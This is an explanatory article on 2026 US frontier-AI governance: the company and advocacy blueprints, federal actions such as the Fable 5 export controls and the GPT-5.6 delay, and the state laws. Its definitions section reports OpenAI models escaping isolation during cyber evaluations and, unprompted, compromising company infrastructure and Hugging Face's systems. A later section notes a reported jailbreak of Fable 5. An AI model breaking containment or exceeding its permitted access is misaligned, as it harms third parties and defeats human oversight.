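# Blueprints for the democratic governance of frontier AI: lasting laws, public technical capacity and resilience

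## What is a governance blueprint for frontier AI?

A governance blueprint for frontier AI is a plan for the laws and public institutions through which a government would oversee the most capable AI systems. Four were published between June and August 2026, three by companies that build such systems (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and one by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. All four are written mainly for the US federal government. The earliest, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), has three elements that recur in different combinations in the other plans: a statute that binds the largest developers, a public body able to test their models, and a programme to build resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm.

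A governance blueprint for frontier AI sets out the duties, powers and bodies its proponents want, and leaves the statutory wording to legislators. It comes a stage before a bill and has no legal force. Because the wording is not yet settled, two organisations can both call for "independent" checks on developers and have quite different checkers in mind.

### Terms the plans share

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as Claude Mythos Preview was in 2026. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, that model found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

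Because the most advanced models keep changing, lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check for themselves. They usually base it on *training computation*, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets it at 10²⁶, ten times as much. A good AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need about 3,200 years to reach the higher threshold, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel.

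The number of operations used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls this measure both too broad and too narrow, and accepts the 10²⁶ threshold only as a placeholder until experts write a standard that measures capability directly. One problem, according to ARI, is that training methods grow more efficient, so a later model may match today's best with less computation.

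An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. *Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control and people cannot readily correct or stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how, during internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, the company's models got round the controls that should have isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The incident fits the first half of the definition of loss of control. The plans' greatest concern is a case that also fits the second half, in which staff notice the problem but cannot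 stop it.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI development that is accelerated by AI. In the simplest example, a model writes code and runs experiments to help build its successor. If the successor does that work better, the next generation may arrive even sooner. OpenAI reports early signs of this in present systems. People still disagree about whether this process would keep accelerating or stall, and ARI points out that the companies holding the evidence have an incentive to keep it private.

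*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI statute. If Congress passed a preemptive law on the same risks, California could no longer enforce its own act, SB 53, where the two overlapped. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant ones" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

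### The dangers in view

Anthropic limits its plan to four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three. It chose them because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. OpenAI's list is nearly the same but also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. ARI adds explosives and harmful manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states.

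Google's scope is narrower. Google wants to replace the FLOP count with a capability standard based on whether a model can help materially with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard leaves out loss of control and automated research, although OpenAI considers recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade.

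The evidence for these dangers is uneven. It is strongest for cyberattacks, where incidents have already occurred and the warnings do not come only from companies that sell models. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months from broad availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, which reports the warning, adds that outside experts did not regard the threat as wholly new, and that the agencies mainly recommended familiar measures such as faster patching and tighter access control.

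Anthropic claims only that, without safeguards, AI could make biological weapons substantially easier to develop. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. The signatories know the work first-hand, but their statement is still a forecast.

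### Why company promises fall short

Most frontier companies already make commitments about these dangers in a published *safety framework*, which describes how they test for severe risks and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. But the company that writes the framework can also rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Revisions can tighten commitments as easily as loosen them, and a changelog does not establish which happened, but Anthropic needed no outsider's consent for either.

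ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, alleging that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments within two years. ARI campaigns for binding standards, so it has an interest in that interpretation. Its legal claim is easier to check. The state laws require developers to publish their safety practices but, according to ARI, none requires those practices to be adequate.

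Developers also evaluate their own systems. Anthropic says that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposes bringing in outside evaluators, but concedes that the field of outside evaluation is not yet mature.

A company that slows down for safety may lose ground to competitors that do not. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. A rule that binds every large developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

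Even a promise kept in full does not settle who should set the pace of AI innovation. OpenAI argues that democratic processes should decide this, rather than any single laboratory, company or special interest. It also gives a practical reason for government involvement: federal agencies have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no private firm can replicate.

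### The plans in order of date

OpenAI's nine-page blueprint names no individual author and is dated 2 June 2026, a day before the company announced it on its website. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, places it in the same week as Altman's meetings with congressional leaders and shortly after a White House executive order on advanced AI. The blueprint's aim is a permanent federal framework, in three parts.

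The first part is a national law built through what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". States have tried out rules on frontier safety and converged on a common core, which mainly requires developers to test for severe risks, publish the results, report incidents and submit to a yearly outside audit. Congress should now adopt that core nationally, add to it, and preempt state laws on the same risks.

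The second part concerns a public evaluator. The Commerce Department already has an AI testing centre, founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It has since been renamed again, but the plans use the 2025 name. OpenAI proposes building it up in stages. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, money, freer hiring rules and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine developers periodically, with recursive self-improvement as an early priority.

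The third part is a government-wide resilience strategy, based on the premise that no evaluation catches everything. It includes biological and cyber defence, export controls on advanced chips, cooperation with other democracies, and a ban on using unevaluated frontier systems on government devices.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework followed in June. The document gives only the month, but the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) dates it to 10 June. The first part, about ten pages, sets out obligations for developers, and the second covers resilience against biological and cyber attack. Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to let government restrict developers. It wants some means to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models and offers legislators several designs, with the option of starting with a lighter one. It presents the whole framework as provisional and says it is more confident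 in some parts than in others.

Google published its white paper on 25 June. Only three of its pages of argument deal with frontier models; the rest cover everyday uses of AI, with sections on work, children, energy, copyright and privacy. For frontier models, Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. It is a little uncertain how binding this would be. The white paper cites bodies that enforce binding rules on their members as its models, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, writes of "voluntary audits" in the post introducing the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body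 also modelled on FINRA on 14 July, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

ARI's blueprint, written by Iskandar Haykel and Morgan C. Plummer and dated 6 August, is the only one of the four from outside the industry. It would require developers' safety frameworks to meet minimum federal standards. Government examiners would do most of the checking, and private verifiers might help later. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research.

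OpenAI published a second part, on cyber defenders, on 21 October. It argues that, for a short period, AI may help those who repair software more than those who attack it. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and asks governments to use it by requiring developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. The paper also places OpenAI's proposals in a series that covers foundations, then cyber defence, then the pacing of frontier development. The November statement by Altman and Brockman touches on pacing, with two principles for limiting how far AI should outstrip human abilities. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, observes, the statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

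| Plan | Statute | Public evaluator | Power to stop releases | Resilience programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Later | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Implied | No | Unstated | No |
| ARI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these cells need explanation. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and hopes that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace them. Google describes national regulation but does not specify the law behind it. Its private body would verify a company's safety practices before a release, but Google does not say what would happen if the company fell short. In ARI's blueprint, the power to stop a release is an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

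### Two senses of "durable"

OpenAI asks for a "durable federal framework capable of evolving alongside the technology itself", which combines two kinds of durability that are better considered separately. A law can survive a change of government, and it can remain suitable as the technology changes. An executive order is less likely to survive a change of government, because the next president can revoke it, while a statute stands until Congress repeals or amends it. But a statute that sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might outlast several presidents and still become unsuitable once developers learn to train dangerous models with less.

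If Congress lets an agency adjust the threshold, the law can keep pace with the technology, but officials appointed by a new administration can adjust the threshold too. ARI tries to limit that risk by allowing the regulator to add dangers to the list and raise the standards, but not to remove a danger or let safety margins fall below the level already set. However, ARI would also have the entire regime expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

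## How does Washington oversee frontier AI without a statute?

During 2026 the United States had no federal statute on frontier models. Washington relied on voluntary testing agreements with companies, an executive order that any later president could revoke, and export-control powers that Congress had granted with other products in mind. President Trump's order rules out mandatory approval of new models. Yet in the month he signed it, the Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and White House officials persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of another.

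### Promises and testing agreements

The voluntary approach began before Trump's second term. In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that outside experts would test their models before release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI access to major new models before and after launch. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails to beat China.

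Under these agreements, government staff can examine a model and tell the developer what they find. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked the findings could still release the model.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the same date as OpenAI's blueprint. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and the Federal Register (2026), which published the order on 5 June, both give that signing date.

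Trump nearly signed an almost identical draft of the executive order in May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had already invited the heads of leading AI companies when it abruptly postponed that draft. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the delay to infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be.

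On paper, those who wanted a voluntary scheme won. Trump's order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, share the lead. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, is only consulted, and the order does not name CAISI. Trump therefore put intelligence and cybersecurity agencies in charge of work that OpenAI, in its blueprint, wants to give to CAISI.

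Under the order, a participating developer can ask whether its model counts as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. Press accounts tend to leave out the partner stage. Breaking Defense (2026), for instance, describes 30 days of access before publication.

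The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was weak at hacking would fall outside the definition, although all four blueprints count biological weapons among the main dangers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump treats AI in the order as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. But he states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

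### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House has also kept the unclassified framework private.

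Some of the framework's content reached the press after officials went through it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people with knowledge of the meetings, who said that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They added that "state of the art" has no clear definition. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This gap is odd because a developer can switch off a closed model if a danger emerges later but cannot recall copies of an open one.

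There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. If the NSA published its tasks, attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. Neither reason applies to an unclassified description of who should submit a model, to whom, and what happens next. Forlini (2026) writes that only a select group of companies would know the details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms outside the briefings may decline to take part because they know too little about the process. Officials told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework later that month.

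### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government took its most forceful action of the year before this framework existed and on a different legal basis. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and a more capable one, Mythos 5. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

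Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

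Anthropic had a commercial interest in this version of events. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting of a much more serious flaw. According to that reporting, another US company had warned senior officials of a method that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code. Outsiders cannot tell which account is accurate because the letter gives no details.

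Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He cited the Commerce Department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power to require a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

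Mayer Brown's lawyers consider both uses new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the ground that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

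Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

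In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the House Committee on Foreign Affairs the government's fuller account. He said that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and pointed to CAISI as the place where such assessments happen.

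### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's models were available again, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios, which reported the request on 25 June, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model.

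OpenAI complied the next day. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners received access at first and that, according to a memo from Sam Altman, officials were approving customers individually. OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's position. But in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them.

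CAISI then tested the model, even though the executive order gives it no such role. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington during the testing to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported a "green light" from the administration, and a White House official objected to the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said. The official also said that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

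This appears to be legally correct, since officials cited no power to stop OpenAI and the executive order disclaims one. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Given that warning, a company that declines a White House request takes a considerable risk.

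### Were releases "regularly" prevented?

In its August blueprint, ARI claims that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The two episodes of June 2026 partly support this. In one, the government removed models already on the market, and in the other it postponed a launch. Both companies had their models in general use within three weeks. "Regularly" is a strong word for two known cases in one month, though other developers may have held models back after conversations that never became public.

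ARI's argument about the criteria is better supported. Anthropic received no written explanation of what was wrong with Fable 5. The threshold that now determines which models are covered is secret, and the companies that attended the August briefing left without a clear definition of "state of the art".

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step was to ask companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The accord has four steps, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) mentions internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called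 the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so no regulator could fine a company that broke its public promise by dismissing its auditor.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, lists the administration officials Emil Michael and Scott Kupor and the Federal Trade Commission chair, Andrew Ferguson, as vice chairs. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The venture capitalist David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

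The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

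The task force's starting point favours the industry. Officials told the Journal that companies would remain mainly responsible for managing risk, and Clayton stressed the danger of falling behind foreign adversaries. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* describes an interview in which Bessent said that people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility".

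The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, though the force may take longer if needed. By December 2026 the visible results were organisational. The Justice Department had formed its own task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI and to handle dealings with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* adds that the department's task force will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

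In Executive Order 14434, Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that Marine Corps guidance on the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing are unchanged. In federal documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" therefore does not imply a system more capable than people.

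### The case for and against the arrangement

Speed is the best argument for governing this way. Five weeks after Trump signed the June order, the government had tested GPT-5.6 and negotiated with OpenAI, and OpenAI had released the model. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff that he did not want the process to last. But in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he calls the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and says that OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth". Altman has reason to be polite because OpenAI needs the government's goodwill, but the changes suggest that the testing had some effect.

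Officials could also reverse a decision quickly. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 by writing another letter, whereas an error in a statute might have stood until Congress amended it. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Mayer Brown points out that the department can still replace its letters with a more precise, published list of the technical features that would subject any company's model to controls.

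Until it does, companies have to guess. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy now reaches individual companies through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also raised concerns about the bureau's approach, asking whether Congress should scrutinise its policies before paying for more enforcement. The events of June support Meeks's objection. If Axios's source was right that GPT-5.6 matched Mythos in capability, the government treated two comparable models differently, giving Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request.

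There is no clear way to appeal such an order. In practice, Anthropic could negotiate with the department that had issued it or go to court while its models stayed offline. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to ask a court within 72 hours to extend the order. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but objects to how they blocked its own. It wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

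The arrangement also depends heavily on who is president. The Congressional Research Service notes that parts of the June order resemble Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

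## Which developers should a national law cover, and what should it require?

While the federal government dealt with companies one at a time, three states passed laws imposing general duties on frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its main duties until 2028. Developers release the same models in these states as everywhere else, so the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal statute that merely repeated them would change little for the largest companies, so the blueprints matter mainly for what they would add to the state laws.

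### The three state laws

The laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53, which the online archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its maker is a "frontier developer", or a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same computation threshold. New York at first combined that threshold with $100 million in computing costs, but adopted California's test in the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

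The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all three states define in the same way. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
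- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold need only publish basic facts, such as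 the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This small difference in wording could matter in court, because it gives New York's attorney general a better argument against a vague document. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and that office can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

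| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
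| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The deadlines differ more than the table suggests because they run from different events. Suppose a developer finds logs on 1 March that give it good reason to believe a serious incident has happened, and confirms the incident on 10 March. New York and Illinois count from the reasonable belief, so the report would be due on 4 March. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If a court took that to mean confirming it, the report would be due on 25 March, three weeks later than in the other two states.

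The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. The fines also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections do not mention these developers.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. In Illinois, operating a frontier model without this statement can cost $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois alone requires a yearly outside audit.

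### Two ways to draw the line

Anthropic and ARI both combine a computation threshold with a financial one, so that a law covers large companies working at the frontier and leaves out university groups and small start-ups. Anthropic would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI would cover a developer that trains a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

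Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters. Developer A is an established business with a mid-sized model. Developer B is a young company that has raised a lot of money and trained a very large model but has few customers so far.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Yearly revenue, all from AI | $600 million | $200 million |
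| Yearly spending on training | Any amount | $150 million |
| Yearly spending on research and development | Any amount | $400 million |
| Anthropic's test | Covered | Not covered |
| ARI's test | Not covered | Covered |
| State laws | Not covered | Lighter duties only |

Developer A meets Anthropic's computation and revenue thresholds, but it uses too little computation to meet ARI's, however much it spends. Developer B exceeds both plans' computation thresholds. Its training budget is well above ARI's spending threshold, but it falls short of both of Anthropic's financial thresholds. Under the state laws, B is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework.

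Missing B looks like the worse mistake. Its model took nearly seven times as much computation as A's, and computation, though crude, is the only sign of danger that either test measures. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not how capable its model is, and a new company may have a dangerous model well before it has half a billion dollars in sales. ARI's spending test is more likely to cover such a company. Anthropic's lower computation threshold has the advantage of covering A, whose model could also be dangerous if A trains efficiently. Congress could combine Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with ARI's $100 million in training costs, but more companies would then have to comply.

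The states count a company's gross revenue from all sources, while Anthropic counts only revenue from AI. A large retailer that trained a frontier model for its own warehouses would therefore be a large developer under the state laws, but it would not be one under Anthropic's test unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

OpenAI says a federal law should focus on the most serious risks without creating unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but it gives no figures for the threshold at which the law would apply. Khan replies that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up reached the frontier, and that the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for compliance. OpenAI's best answer is that it wants Congress to build on the three state laws, which already have a threshold, but this would leave open who pays.

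### What the blueprints would add

Anthropic's main addition to the state laws is a public risk report every six months. The state laws tie publication to the release of a model, so a company that released nothing for a year would have no new transparency report to write. The risk report would cover all the models a company offers, along with any substantially riskier ones it uses internally, and would estimate the danger that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also proposes that someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything, which is a harder standard to meet than a list of required headings. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its framework and certify every year that it had followed it. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, which would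 address the small size of the state fines.

However, Anthropic would give developers more time to report incidents than New York and Illinois do. They would have 15 days from when they had reason to believe an incident had happened, so the report in the example above would be due on 16 March. The extra time for engineers to establish the facts is of little benefit, because the state laws already let a company send a short first report and amend it later.

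ARI would go further and have a federal regulator decide what a framework must contain. The states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework but do not require the framework to be adequate, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments. Under ARI's plan, developers would have to explain how they test for each danger and why those tests are sufficient, which results would make them act, and under what conditions they would stop developing or deploying a model.

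Some of these dangers have no agreed standard of adequacy. Khan notes that experts lack accepted ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. ARI would start from what companies already do. If three developers test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, for instance, the regulator could require the same of a fourth. This is a sensible start, but it could make companies more careful about what they publish, because their voluntary practices might become mandatory. ARI's proposal reduces that risk by letting the regulator draw on government and independent research and set standards above industry practice.

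OpenAI's additions are less precise. OpenAI would require companies to evaluate severe risks, adopt safeguards and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable. It would also directly require them to protect against both hackers and insiders, whereas the state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to follow that description. Anthropic would extend the security requirements to the whole development environment, including the computers used for training. It would also require companies to test their own defences and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found.

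### Reporting on automated research

All three of these plans would have developers report on how much AI is speeding up AI development, which the state definition of catastrophic risk omits. OpenAI would have companies track their progress towards recursive self-improvement and share measurements with CAISI. Khan objects that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it, and OpenAI would leave CAISI to develop the measurement methods.

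ARI avoids much of this problem by asking for quantities that an examiner could check. Each quarterly filing would show how much of a developer's computation goes to research that AI does autonomously, and how much of that research people review. A filing might state that AI agents designed and ran experiments using 40% of the company's research computation, and that staff examined one result in 50. Estimates that are harder to audit, such as the number of researcher hours the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also have to say whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the results, and whether they can intervene before the results enter the wider research process.

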